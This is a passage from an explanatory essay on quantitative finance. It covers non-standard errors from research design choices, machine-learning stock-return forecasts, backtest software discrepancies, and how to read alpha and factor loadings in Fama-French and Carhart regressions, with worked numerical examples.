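Weighting also changes which model looks better. The elastic net does worse than the three-variable regression with value weights and much better with equal weights. The random forest has the highest value-weighted Sharpe ratio of any model that isn't a neural network, but with equal weights it falls behind principal components regression and boosted trees. NN4, however, is the best model under all three methods.

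Value weighting is closer to what a large investor could do, but equal weighting better matches how Gu and colleagues trained their models, since an error on a tiny company counted as much as an error on a giant one. Researchers could instead change the weights used in training. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, Clint Howard examined this option in a 2024 paper and noted that equal weights are the norm in training, although the choice affects the trading strategies.

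### Non-standard errors

A non-standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across different reasonable ways of analysing the same data. If $n$ designs give average spreads $\bar S_1, \dots, \bar S_n$, and the mean of these is $m$, then

$$NSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\bar S_k - m)^2}$$

The standard deviation of NN4's average spreads across the three designs (2.26%, 3.33% and 2.26%) is 0.62 percentage points. The ordinary standard errors of these averages are between 0.24 and 0.31 points. Three designs are too few for a reliable comparison, but the example shows how the calculation works.

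The ordinary standard error measures sampling error, which is how much the result would vary across different samples of returns. The non-standard error measures how much the result would vary if different researchers analysed the same sample. Sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, but another ten years of returns won't settle choices such as whether to weight stocks equally. The two errors overlap somewhat, because portfolios that hold different stocks will have different average returns by chance, even if their expected returns are the same.

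The term "non-standard error" comes from a project led by the economist Albert Menkveld, in which 164 research teams tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. When the teams tested whether the market had become more efficient, the non-standard error was 1.6 times the standard error, even after the organisers limited the influence of extreme estimates, according to CXO Advisory's *Science as Done by Humans*. Feedback from peer reviewers brought the teams' answers closer together.

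Walter and colleagues ran every combination of choices by computer instead of recruiting teams. They took 40 characteristics that earlier studies had linked to returns, such as momentum and growth in company assets, and sorted US stocks on each one from 1968 to 2021. They varied 14 decisions, which gave up to 69,120 versions of each sort and almost 2.2 million in total. The average spread was 0.37% a month. Non-standard errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 percentage points and averaged 0.15, slightly more than the average standard error of 0.14.

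The number of groups, the weighting, and the exclusion of loss-making or small companies were among the most influential choices. The effects below are on the average monthly spread after an adjustment for movements in the overall market:

| Choice | Lower average | Higher average |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 0.40% (five) | 0.51% (ten) |
| Microcaps | 0.40% (excluded) | 0.50% (included) |
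| Breakpoints | 0.40% (NYSE) | 0.50% (all exchanges) |
| Loss-making companies | 0.42% (excluded) | 0.48% (included) |
| Weighting | 0.42% (value) | 0.48% (equal) |

Some of this variation arises because researchers who use tenths and researchers who use fifths are measuring different things, and they may both be right. The normal-distribution formula implies that the spread between tenths should be 3.51/2.80, or about 1.25, times the spread between fifths, and the actual ratio was about 1.28. However, when Walter and colleagues fixed the number of groups, the weighting, the breakpoints and the type of sort for asset growth, the other ten decisions still produced sizeable differences.

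Other choices mattered only for certain characteristics. Excluding financial companies had a large effect on sorts by profitability but little effect on most others. Excluding companies with negative book equity made almost no difference.

Soebhag, Van Vliet and Verwijmeren (2024), in *Non-standard errors in asset pricing*, studied the same problem in factors, the standard long-short portfolios that researchers use to explain other portfolios' returns. They built each of eleven factors in 256 ways by combining eight two-way choices. The value factor buys stocks that are cheap relative to their accounting value and shorts expensive ones. Its Sharpe ratio ranged from 0.18, which is very weak, to 1.24, which is very strong, according to CXO Advisory's *Factor Exploitability Uncertainty Due to Study Design Choices*, which summarizes the 2022 version of the paper.

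### Does the sign survive?

Walter and colleagues found that, on average, 98% of the versions of a sort had a positive spread and 65% had a t-statistic above 1.96. They argue that the size of most premiums is uncertain but their sign is "remarkably robust". They also suggest that trying many versions of a sort may be a better check on a new discovery than demanding ever higher t-statistics.

One exception was a measure of how lopsided a stock's returns are. Sorting on it gave an average spread of only 0.01% a month, and the spread was zero or negative in 38% of versions. Another exception was debt relative to market value, which gave a positive spread in 92% of versions but almost never a statistically significant one.

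I think robustness of this kind rules out only one type of false discovery.

A profit in most versions of a sort shows that the result does not depend on one lucky combination of choices. It does not show that the premium is real, because every version uses the same history. When Walter and colleagues changed one decision at a time, the monthly returns before and after the change had an average correlation of between 0.86 and 0.99. So if a characteristic with no predictive value happened to earn high returns over half a century, nearly every version of the sort would show a profit. They also set the direction of each spread to match the original study's finding, often using some of the same data, which makes positive results more likely.

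### Choices in the forecasting model

Machine-learning forecasts require training, which adds decisions that a sort on a single characteristic doesn't involve. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024), in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, varied seven of these decisions. They combined eleven algorithms, three definitions of the return to be predicted and five two-way choices, which gave 11 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,056 models. The two-way choices included whether to predict the return itself or a category such as "outperformer", and whether to train on all past data (an expanding window) or only on recent years (a rolling window).

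They tested every model on US stocks from 1987 to 2021 with value-weighted top and bottom tenths. The average spread ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% a month and the Sharpe ratio from 0.08 to 1.82. The non-standard error was 59% larger than the standard error. A dollar invested in 1987 would have become anything from $0.94 to $2,652 by 2021, according to Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. These figures ignore trading costs, as Robeco's *Better by design* (2024) points out. (Robeco is an asset manager that employs Hanauer and sells strategies of this kind.)

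The most influential choices were the treatment of unpublished predictors, the training window, the form of the target, the algorithm and the definition of the return. Selecting predictors in advance and changing the training sample had little effect.

Restricting models to already published predictors lowered the average spread by 0.52 percentage points a month. A test that includes predictors from later papers relies on hindsight, which is called look-ahead bias. Li and colleagues questioned Gu and colleagues' predictors for this reason. The design that turned $1 into $2,652 used predictors before their publication. Some of the variation across the 1,056 models therefore comes from a choice that many readers would consider a flaw.

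It is less clear which return the model should predict. Gu and colleagues predicted each stock's return above the safe rate, but Chen and colleagues got larger spreads by predicting its return relative to the market. This makes sense because market movements cancel out of the spread, and removing them leaves the model with less noise to fit.

These choices also affect one of the main conclusions of the literature, that flexible models beat linear ones. Chen and colleagues found that non-linear models significantly outperformed ordinary linear regression only when the researcher predicted returns relative to the market, predicted continuous returns instead of categories, or used an expanding window. Gu and colleagues made the last two choices.

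Vaibhav Lalwani, Vedprakash Meshram and Varun Jindal compared 1,152 machine-learning strategies, focusing on sample filters and portfolio construction, which Chen and colleagues mostly held fixed. Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios* quotes their main findings. Including microcaps, including low-priced stocks and weighting stocks equally each raised average returns considerably. Value weighting and excluding microcaps reduced the non-standard errors, but left them about as large as ordinary standard errors.

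The length of the training window even affected how far boosted trees outperformed neural networks. With short windows, boosted trees earned 1.41% a month and neural networks 0.87%. With long windows, they earned 1.45% and 1.41%, so the difference almost disappeared. Random forests did worse than both. They were also the weakest algorithm on average in Chen and colleagues' results, although they beat boosted trees in Gu and colleagues' value-weighted results.

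Chen and colleagues put the ratio of non-standard to standard error at 1.99 for Lalwani's value-weighted strategies, 1.59 for their own models and 1.06 for the factors of Soebhag and colleagues. These ratios are only loosely comparable, because adding more extreme options to the list of choices will increase any of them.

### Different software, different results

The result can depend on the software even when every choice is fixed. A backtest simulates trading on past data, and many researchers run it with a ready-made program, or engine. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) ran 15 strategies through five engines, using the same trading costs and the same prices for 180 large US companies from 2020 to 2024.

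Without trading costs, all five engines gave identical results. With costs, the largest gap in total return between any two engines was below 0.75% for 12 of the 15 strategies. It reached 3.71% for a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month and paid 0.36% per trade. Each strategy's Sharpe ratio had the same sign in all five engines.

The results differed because the engines charged costs in different ways, some of which were errors. By default, Backtrader, a popular free engine, divides the commission rate the user enters by 100. Yin and colleagues excluded another engine, NautilusTrader, partly because it stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days and charged commissions twice. The gap of 3.71% covers only the engines that passed their checks, so someone who picks an engine without testing it could get a result that is much further off.

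Gu and colleagues' spreads ignore trading costs, so this problem should matter little for them. But the evidence that engines agree perfectly without costs comes from only one strategy, which switched between two assets. Sorting thousands of stocks every month creates many more opportunities for software errors. Running the same strategy through a second engine is an easy way to check whether the results agree.

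### Reporting the whole distribution

The natural response to non-standard errors is to report results for every defensible combination of choices, instead of one preferred design and a few robustness checks. Quantpedia attributes this proposal to Walter and colleagues, and a more modest one to Soebhag and colleagues, who suggest showing results for the major choices only. Because training thousands of machine learning models takes so much computing, Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal prefer a middle course for machine learning, in which a researcher first identifies the influential choices in a small analysis and then reports all combinations of those.

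Much of the distribution of results takes little computation to produce, however. Weighting, breakpoints and the number of groups matter only after the model has made its forecasts, so a researcher can train a model once and sort its forecasts in hundreds of ways. Only changes to the training, such as a new target or window, require fitting the model again.

A useful report would give the median spread across designs, the range that contains most of the spreads, the share that are positive, and the rank of the headline result. If the headline result ranks near the top, readers should expect a typical design to do worse. The researcher should also fix the list of designs before seeing any results, because choosing the best design afterwards can make even a worthless forecast look good.

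Researchers still have to judge which designs are defensible. They should leave out designs that use information investors did not have, or at least show them separately. Equal-weighted and value-weighted results are both defensible, but they measure different things, and pooling them would hide the fact that much of the equal-weighted profit of NN4's portfolio came from microcaps.

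## What do alpha and factor loadings mean?

Alpha is the part of a portfolio's average return not explained by its exposure to known return patterns, and factor loadings measure that exposure. Researchers estimate both by regressing the portfolio's monthly returns on the returns of a few standard portfolios, called factors. Alpha matters because a model can produce a large spread from momentum alone, and an investor could earn the same profit without a neural network by sorting stocks on their past returns.

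### From one factor to six

The method goes back to *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964* (Jensen, 1968), which tested whether the managers of 115 mutual funds could forecast stock prices. Earlier studies had mostly ranked funds against each other, but the best fund in a bad group may still be bad. Jensen wanted an absolute standard that also allowed for risk, since risky portfolios should earn more on average even if nobody can forecast prices.

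He took the standard from the capital asset pricing model, which William Sharpe, John Lintner and Jack Treynor had each derived independently. In that model, a portfolio's expected excess return is its beta times the expected excess return on the whole market. Beta is the covariance of the portfolio's return with the market's, divided by the variance of the market's return. Jensen's regression is

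$$R_t - R_{F,t} = \alpha + \beta\,(R_{M,t} - R_{F,t}) + e_t$$

where $R_t$ is the fund's return, $R_{F,t}$ is the safe return, $R_{M,t}$ is the market's return and $e_t$ is the part of the fund's return that the regression leaves unexplained. Suppose a fund has a beta of 1.2 and the market beats Treasury bills by 0.6% a month. The model implies that the fund should beat bills by 0.72%. If it beats them by 0.80%, its alpha is 0.08%.

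If the pricing model is right, alpha should be zero for someone who buys stocks at random and holds them. Jensen therefore interpreted a positive alpha as the extra return from a manager's forecasting ability. Alpha can also be negative, for example when a fund spends a lot on research that doesn't work. The regression gives a standard error for alpha, so a researcher can check whether the result might be luck.

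Jensen's interpretation fails if some simple rule beats the market model without any forecasting. By the early 1990s, researchers knew of two such patterns, the high average returns of small companies and of companies with high book-to-market ratios. Fama and French added a factor for each in 1993:

$$R_t - R_{F,t} = \alpha + b\,MKT_t + s\,SMB_t + h\,HML_t + e_t$$

$MKT$ is the market's excess return. $SMB$ ("small minus big") is the return on small companies minus the return on big ones, and $HML$ ("high minus low") is the return on companies with high book-to-market ratios minus the return on those with low ones. The coefficients $b$, $s$ and $h$ are the loadings. In 1997 Mark Carhart added momentum, which gives the four-factor model:

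$$R_t - R_{F,t} = \alpha + b\,MKT_t + s\,SMB_t + h\,HML_t + m\,MOM_t + e_t$$

Fama and French (2013), in *A Five-Factor Asset Pricing Model*, went back to the three-factor model and added profitability and investment instead:

$$R_t - R_{F,t} = \alpha + b\,MKT_t + s\,SMB_t + h\,HML_t + r\,RMW_t + c\,CMA_t + e_t$$

$RMW$ is "robust minus weak" profitability. $CMA$ is "conservative minus aggressive" investment, or companies whose assets grow slowly minus those whose assets grow fast. Gu and colleagues use these five factors plus momentum.

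Fama and French justified the two new factors with a valuation formula. If a share is worth its expected dividends discounted at a rate $\rho$, which is roughly its long-run expected return, then

$$\frac{M_t}{B_t} = \frac{1}{B_t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty} \frac{E[Y_{t+\tau} - \Delta B_{t+\tau}]}{(1+\rho)^{\tau}}$$

where $M_t$ is the company's market value, $B_t$ is its book equity, $Y$ is its earnings and $\Delta B$ is the growth in book equity, which is money the company keeps instead of paying out. Take a company worth $100 that is expected to earn $10 every year and keep $2 of it. Shareholders get $8 a year, so the expected return is 8%. If the company cost only $80, the expected return would be 10%. It would also be 10% if the price were $100 and earnings were $12. If the company kept $5 of its $10, the expected return would be only 5%. So a low price, high profitability and low investment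 each imply a higher expected return when everything else is equal.

The formula holds whether or not investors set prices sensibly. A stock may have a high expected return because it is risky or because investors have underpriced it, and the loadings cannot show which explanation is correct.

### How the factors are built

*Description of Fama/French 5 Factors (2x3)*, from the Tuck School of Business, explains how most of the factors are constructed. It is part of the online library where French publishes the factor returns.

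For the value factor, the first step is to split stocks into small and big at the median market value of NYSE companies. The second is to split them separately into three groups by book-to-market ratio, at the 30th and 70th NYSE percentiles. The two splits together produce six portfolios, each weighted by market value. The returns below are for June 2025, from Tuck School of Business' *Data Library*:

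| | Value (high book-to-market) | Neutral | Growth (low book-to-market) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.77% | 5.64% | 6.47% |
| Big | 4.10% | 4.71% | 5.60% |

The value factor is the average of the two value portfolios minus the average of the two growth portfolios:

$$HML = \tfrac{1}{2}(4.77 + 4.10) - \tfrac{1}{2}(6.47 + 5.60) = -1.60\%$$

Value stocks went up that month, but growth stocks went up more, so the factor lost money. The calculation gives small and big companies equal weight, which makes the factor roughly neutral to size and gives small companies far more influence than their share of the market would. That influence matters because Fama and French found a much stronger value effect among small stocks. Between 1963 and 2012, the fifth of stocks with the highest book-to-market ratios beat the fifth with the lowest by 0.92 percentage points a month among the smallest companies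 and by 0.16 points among the largest.

The profitability and investment factors are built the same way, but with a different second sort. Profitability is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, overheads and interest, divided by book equity. Investment is the growth in total assets over the previous financial year. In June 2025 the profitability factor returned −3.19% and the investment factor 1.45%.

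The size factor is the average return of the small portfolios minus the average return of the big ones. The three-factor version uses only the six portfolios in the table and returned 0.83% in June 2025. The five-factor version averages over all three sorts (book-to-market, profitability and investment) and returned −0.02% in the same month. Two researchers who both say they controlled for size may therefore have used noticeably different factors.

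According to Tuck School of Business' *Detail for Monthly Momentum Factor (Mom)*, the momentum factor also sorts companies into two groups by size and three by a second variable, their return over the eleven months ending one month before the portfolio is formed. The factor buys winners and shorts losers, with equal weight on small and big companies. Momentum changes quickly, so the library re-forms these portfolios every month, rather than once a year as it does for the other factors.

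### Why no safe rate is subtracted from a spread

The left-hand side of the regressions above is a return minus the safe rate. For a top-minus-bottom spread, it is just the spread, $S_t$, because the safe rate cancels in any self-financing portfolio. Every factor except the market is also self-financing, so the market is the only factor with the safe rate subtracted.

It is easy to subtract the safe rate from a long-short spread by mistake. If bills paid a steady 0.3% a month, doing so would leave the loadings correct but make the monthly alpha 0.3 percentage points too low. A researcher who regresses only the long leg does have to subtract the safe rate, because a single leg is not self-financing.

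### Splitting the average return

Least-squares regression chooses the intercept so that the unexplained parts $e_t$ average exactly zero. Taking the average of both sides of the Carhart regression therefore gives

$$\bar{S} = \alpha + b\,\overline{MKT} + s\,\overline{SMB} + h\,\overline{HML} + m\,\overline{MOM}$$

where a bar means the average over the sample. In words, the average spread equals alpha plus each loading times the average return of its factor. This is an exact identity for the estimated coefficients, so it is a good way to check a published table.

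Take an invented strategy with 360 months of returns, an average spread of 1.00% a month and a standard deviation of 6%. The Carhart regression has an R-squared of 47% and gives these estimates:

| | Estimate | t-statistic | Average factor return | Contribution to the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market loading | −0.20 | −4.0 | 0.70% | −0.14% |
| Size loading | 0.60 | 7.5 | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Value loading | −0.10 | −1.3 | 0.30% | −0.03% |
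| Momentum loading | 0.80 | 16.0 | 0.60% | 0.48% |
| Alpha | 0.63% | 2.6 | | 0.63% |
| Total | | | | 1.00% |

The market loading of −0.20 means that when the market's return is one percentage point higher, the spread tends to be 0.2 points lower, provided the other factors stay the same. A spread's loading is the long leg's loading minus the short leg's, so −0.20 could come from a loading of 0.95 for the stocks bought and 1.15 for the stocks sold short. Since the market went up on average, this negative loading lowered the strategy's average return by 0.14% a month.

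The size loading of 0.60 is large, and its t-statistic leaves little doubt that the long leg behaves more like small companies than the short leg does. But small companies beat big ones by only 0.10% a month in this example, so the tilt added 0.06% a month. A large loading can explain much of the variation in a strategy's returns but little of its average return.

The value loading is slightly negative, which suggests a tilt towards growth stocks, but with a t-statistic of −1.3 it could easily be noise. Researchers would normally keep the value factor in the regression anyway, because dropping factors after seeing the results would give them another chance to pick a flattering alpha.

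Momentum explains almost half the profit. With a loading of 0.80, the strategy behaves much as if every dollar in it included 80 cents of the standard momentum portfolio. The loading measures how the strategy's returns move with those of the momentum portfolio, so a forecasting model could produce this loading without using past returns as a predictor. It might have selected recent winners because of some other characteristic they share.

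The remaining 0.63% is alpha. It is also the average return on a hedged version of the strategy. For each dollar in the spread, an investor would buy 20 cents of the market with borrowed money and 10 cents of the value factor, and would bet against 60 cents of the size factor and 80 cents of momentum. Over the sample, the resulting portfolio had no exposure to any of the four factors. (A real investor would have had to guess the loadings in advance.)

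Alpha depends on which factors the model includes, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the model. If the researcher had included only the market, and its loading had still been −0.20, alpha would have been 1.14%, more than the spread.

Individual loadings can mislead as well. Fama and French warn that their value factor doesn't isolate the effect of book-to-market, because companies with high book-to-market ratios also tend to have low profitability and low investment. The value, profitability and investment loadings together account for all three patterns, but each loading alone may reflect a mixture of them. Two portfolios with the same value loading could therefore hold quite different kinds of companies.

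### The alphas of Gu, Kelly and Xiu

Gu and colleagues regressed each model's value-weighted spread on the six factors. The table gives monthly percentages, except for the t-statistics and the annualised information ratios, which the next part explains. The third column is the spread minus alpha.

| Model | Average spread | Alpha | Part due to factors | t-statistic of alpha | R-squared | Information ratio |
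|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 2.76 | 79 | 0.54 |
| Partial least squares | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.09 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Principal components regression | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 2.89 | 39 | 0.57 |
| Elastic net | 0.60 | −0.23 | 0.83 | −0.89 | 28 | −0.17 |
| Generalised linear model | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.68 | 31 | 0.33 |
| Random forest | 1.62 | 1.20 | 0.42 | 3.95 | 13 | 0.77 |
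| Boosted trees | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 3.11 | 21 | 0.61 |
| Neural network, 1 layer | 1.81 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 4.68 | 28 | 0.92 |
| Neural network, 2 layers | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 4.74 | 26 | 0.93 |
| Neural network, 3 layers | 2.12 | 1.52 | 0.60 | 4.92 | 21 | 0.96 |
| NN4 | 2.26 | 1.76 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 20 | 1.18 |
| Neural network, 5 layers | 1.97 | 1.43 | 0.54 | 4.71 | 18 | 0.92 |

NN4's spread falls from 2.26% to an alpha of 1.76%, so the factors account for only about a fifth of it. The three-variable regression's spread falls from 0.94% to an alpha of 0.39%, and the factors explain 79% of its variance (the R-squared). This is expected because the regression ranks stocks by size, book-to-market and momentum, and three of the six factors come from sorts on the same characteristics.

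I was surprised by how similar the third column of this table is for these two models. The factors contributed 0.55% a month to the simple regression's return and 0.50% to NN4's. NN4's entire advantage over the regression therefore comes from its alpha, not from bigger positions in size, value or momentum.

The elastic net has a spread of 0.60% a month but an alpha of −0.23%, because holding the factors in proportion to its loadings would have earned 0.83%. The alpha's t-statistic is −0.89, so there is no good evidence that the true alpha is negative, but there is also no sign of useful information beyond the factors. Partial least squares and the generalised linear model have no significant alpha either, although their spreads have t-statistics of about 4.

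Some models with similar spreads have very different alphas. The spread was 0.99% a month for boosted trees and 1.02% for partial least squares, but their alphas were 0.66% and 0.24%. Ranking the models by spread alone would put partial least squares slightly ahead.

R-squared measures how much of the month-to-month variation in a spread's return the factors explain, which is different from the share of its average profit that they explain. The factors explain 35% of the variation in the partial least squares spread but 76% of its average. A high R-squared also makes alpha easier to measure, because less noise is left unexplained. The three-variable regression and the generalised linear model have almost equal alphas (0.39% and 0.38%), but only the first is significant at the 5% level.

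With equal weights, all twelve alphas are positive and significant. NN4's rises to 3.08% a month, with a t-statistic of 12.28, and the elastic net's goes from −0.23% to 1.32%, with a t-statistic of 4.77. So the elastic net seems to have skill only when the stocks are equally weighted. As with the spreads, microcaps probably account for much of the difference between the two weightings. These t-statistics are not adjusted for the number of models tried.

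### What alpha is worth to an investor

For an investor who already holds the factors, how much a new strategy would improve the whole portfolio depends on its alpha relative to the risk that the factors can't hedge. The information ratio measures this by dividing alpha by the standard deviation of the part of the strategy's return that the factors don't explain.

The table of spreads and the table of alphas together are enough to check NN4's ratio. Its spread has a standard deviation of 5.80% a month, and the factors explain 20.47% of the variance, so the unexplained part has a standard deviation of

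$$5.80\% \times \sqrt{1 - 0.2047} = 5.17\%$$

The monthly information ratio is 1.76/5.17, or 0.340. Multiplying by √12 gives 1.18, the value Gu and colleagues report. The same calculation reproduces the other eleven ratios to within about 0.01.

The next step is to work out the best Sharpe ratio that the investor can reach. The hedged strategy has a Sharpe ratio equal to the information ratio, $IR$, and it is uncorrelated with the factors. Let $SR_f$ be the Sharpe ratio of the best combination of factors. Scale both investments so that each has a standard deviation of one, which makes their average returns $IR$ and $SR_f$. Holding $x$ units of the factors and $y$ units of the hedged strategy gives a Sharpe ratio of

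$$\frac{x\,SR_f + y\,IR}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}}$$

The denominator is this simple because the two are uncorrelated. The ratio is highest when $x$ and $y$ are in the same proportion as $SR_f$ and $IR$. Substituting $x = SR_f$ and $y = IR$ gives

$$SR_{best}^2 = SR_f^2 + IR^2$$

So the best attainable squared Sharpe ratio rises by the squared information ratio. If the factors alone offer a Sharpe ratio of 1.0, adding NN4 raises it to √(1.0² + 1.18²), or 1.55. Adding the three-variable regression instead would raise it to only 1.14. The elastic net would raise it to 1.01, and only if the investor bet against the model's forecasts.

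The 1.0 is an assumption. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best combination of factors had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.8 for the three-factor model and 1.3 for the five-factor model. NN4 would raise those ratios to 1.43 and 1.76. All of these results are upper limits, since they assume the investor knows the best weights and pays nothing to trade.

The identity also implies that any portfolio with a higher Sharpe ratio than the factors' best combination must have a nonzero alpha, since with an information ratio of zero it could not beat that combination. But a portfolio can have a nonzero alpha without having a higher Sharpe ratio. The three-variable regression has a Sharpe ratio of 0.61, well below 1.0, yet it still adds something to the factors because part of its return is unrelated to them.

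A well-known test uses the same comparison of Sharpe ratios. Michael Gibbons, Stephen Ross and Jay Shanken published it in 1989 as a way to test whether the alphas of several portfolios are all zero. With $N$ portfolios, $K$ factors and $T$ months, the statistic is

$$F = \frac{T - N - K}{N} \times \frac{SR_{best}^2 - SR_f^2}{1 + SR_f^2}$$

where the Sharpe ratios are monthly and $SR_{best}$ comes from the best combination of the factors and all $N$ portfolios. If the portfolios add nothing, the two Sharpe ratios should differ only by chance. Under the null hypothesis, and with normally distributed errors that are independent over time, the statistic follows an F distribution with $N$ and $T - N - K$ degrees of freedom.

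For a single portfolio, the statistic is the square of alpha's t-statistic. NN4 has 360 months and six factors, so the first term is 353. With an annualised factor Sharpe ratio of 1.3, the formula gives an F of about 36 and a t-statistic of about 6.0, which matches the reported value. The test is more useful when a researcher has many portfolios, such as the ten groups from one sort, and wants to test their alphas together instead of one at a time. Fama and French's five-factor model fails this test on the portfolios they tried, although they consider it an acceptable description of average returns for applied purposes.

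### Why each leg needs its own regression

If the regressions use the same factors and months, the spread's alpha is exactly the top group's alpha minus the bottom group's, and the same holds for every loading. A regression on the spread alone therefore doesn't show how much of the alpha comes from each group, which matters to investors who can't sell short or find it expensive.

It can also hide risks that the two legs share. NN4's top and bottom groups had monthly standard deviations of 7.51% and 7.69%, compared with 4.26% for its fifth group, so the model put volatile stocks at both ends. Much of that risk cancels in the spread, which has a standard deviation of 5.80%, but an investor who held only the long leg would have borne all of that leg's risk.

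A 2026 study of stocks ranked by an AI agent shows how much the separate regressions can add. Every trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers asked a large language model with web search to rate each company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. They then formed value-weighted portfolios of the 20 stocks with the highest ratings and the 20 with the lowest, and measured returns from one morning's opening price to the next. These are the six-factor results for the one-day ratings, with alphas in percent per day and t-statistics in brackets:

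| | Top 20 | Bottom 20 | Top minus bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.334 (2.96) | −0.129 (−1.02) | 0.463 (2.69) |
| Market | 0.347 (1.82) | 0.647 (3.08) | −0.300 (−1.13) |
| Size | −0.013 (−0.04) | 0.588 (2.11) | −0.601 (−1.57) |
| Value | −0.883 (−3.60) | 0.612 (1.96) | −1.494 (−3.66) |
| Profitability | 0.191 (0.70) | −0.279 (−1.20) | 0.471 (1.32) |
| Investment | 0.237 (0.55) | −0.187 (−0.49) | 0.424 (0.70) |
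| Momentum | −0.194 (−1.18) | −0.711 (−4.05) | 0.516 (1.97) |

The long leg earned 0.334 of the 0.463 percentage points of alpha, or 72%. The rest came from shorting the bottom group, whose alpha was −0.129%. With 100 stocks in each leg, the top group's alpha was 0.200% a day and the bottom group's was 0.004%, so the short leg contributed nothing. The researchers conclude that the agent can pick winners but cannot reliably identify losers.

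The momentum loadings are the best argument for running separate regressions on the top 20 and bottom 20. The spread's loading of 0.516 comes entirely from the bottom 20, which behaved like recent losers. The top 20 had a slightly negative loading, so the spread's loading alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the agent bought recent winners.

There are several reasons for caution about these results:

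- The regressions use only 158 trading days. An alpha of 0.334% a day would be about 84% a year, which nobody should expect to last.
- The evidence that the two legs differ is weak. The long leg contributed 0.205 points more than the short leg, but the reported t-statistics imply a standard error of about 0.17 for that gap. One leg is significant and the other is not, yet the difference between them could be chance.
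- The study gives two different alphas for the same portfolio. Its tables have 0.334% for the top 20, while its abstract and text have 0.184%, with a t-statistic of 2.46.
- The top group's market loading of 0.347 is strangely low for a portfolio that often held Nvidia and Broadcom. The standard daily factors measure returns from close to close. If the researchers used those, the portfolio and the factors covered different hours, which would push the loadings towards zero.

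The last problem would also affect alpha. The study's one-factor regression has a market loading of 0.470 and an alpha of 0.301%, which together imply that the market beat the safe rate by about 0.15% a day. With a market loading of 1, the one-factor alpha would fall to about 0.22%.

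## When does alpha reflect a poor benchmark?

A significant alpha can mean that the forecast is good or that the factor model is bad. The null hypothesis of zero alpha assumes both that the forecast adds nothing to known return patterns and that the factor model measures those patterns correctly. If alpha clearly differs from zero, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the regression cannot show which. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Eugene Fama described it in 1970 for tests of market efficiency, the idea that prices reflect all available information. These tests need a model of what returns should be, and that model may be wrong.

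Let $E[S]$ be the spread's expected return, $E_{true}$ the return that a perfect model of the known patterns would assign to it, and $E_{model}$ the return that the researcher's factors assign to it. Then

$$\alpha = E[S] - E_{model} = (E[S] - E_{true}) + (E_{true} - E_{model})$$

The first bracket is what the forecast adds, and the second is the error in the benchmark. If the forecast adds 0.2% a month and the benchmark error is 0.4%, alpha is 0.6%. It is also 0.6% if the forecast adds 0.4% and the benchmark error is 0.2%. An alpha of zero is ambiguous too, because a benchmark that is too demanding can offset the gain from a useful forecast.

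Benchmark error can show up as alpha when a forecast sorts stocks by a characteristic whose returns the factor model explains poorly. A random forecast avoids this because it puts the same mix of stocks in both legs on average, so any benchmark error cancels out of the spread.

### Risk, mispricing or measurement error

Alpha may be a reward for a risk that the factors leave out. Fama and French interpreted the size and value premiums as rewards for risk when they built their three-factor model. If an alpha is such a reward, the stocks in the portfolio should tend to move together, and the portfolio should do badly when losses hurt most, such as in recessions. The premium should also persist after everyone learns about it, because investors will still dislike the risk.

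Alternatively, investors may have made mistakes that the forecast identifies. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1994 that investors overpay for companies that have grown quickly. They found that cheap stocks did no worse than the stocks of these companies in the months when the market fell most, which is evidence against the risk explanation. Profits from mispricing should be largest among stocks that are hard to trade or sell short, and should shrink as more investors learn about the mispricing. But a shrinking profit is weak evidence of mispricing, because an alpha that was only luck would disappear too.

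The size of an alpha is another clue. Craig MacKinlay pointed out in 1995 that a missing risk factor can explain only a limited alpha, because no risk should earn vastly more than others for the same volatility. NN4, the best model in the study by Gu and colleagues, has an annualised information ratio of 1.18, while the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 over the same period. To account for NN4's alpha, an omitted risk would have to earn more than twice as much per unit of volatility as the stock market. That seems implausible, although investors may still not have been able to collect the profit.

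The remaining possibility is that the factors or the loadings are wrong. This is the easiest explanation to check, because a researcher can rebuild the factors, let the loadings change, or run the same regression on a portfolio built without forecasts.

### Passive indices with significant alphas

Cremers, Petajisto and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Should Benchmark Indices Have Alpha?*, ran that last check on stock indices. The Russell 2000 covers smaller companies than the S&P 500. Together the two indices make up about 85% of the value of the US market, and an investor can hold either through a cheap index fund. Their alphas should be close to zero, but Cremers and colleagues found these annual alphas with the Carhart four-factor model for 1980–2005:

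| Portfolio | Alpha per year | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.82% | 2.78 |
| Russell 2000 | −2.41% | −3.21 |
| Growth stocks in the S&P 500 minus growth stocks in the Russell 2000 | 5.23% | 4.23 |

The portfolio in the last row has the same form as a top-minus-bottom spread. A "forecast" that always ranked large growth companies at the top and small growth companies at the bottom would have earned its alpha of 0.44% a month with nothing learned from the data. That is more than the 0.39% alpha of Gu and colleagues' three-variable regression. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different factors and periods, but an alpha of about 0.4% a month is not enough to establish forecasting skill. A benchmark error of this size would explain only a quarter of NN4's alpha of 1.76%.

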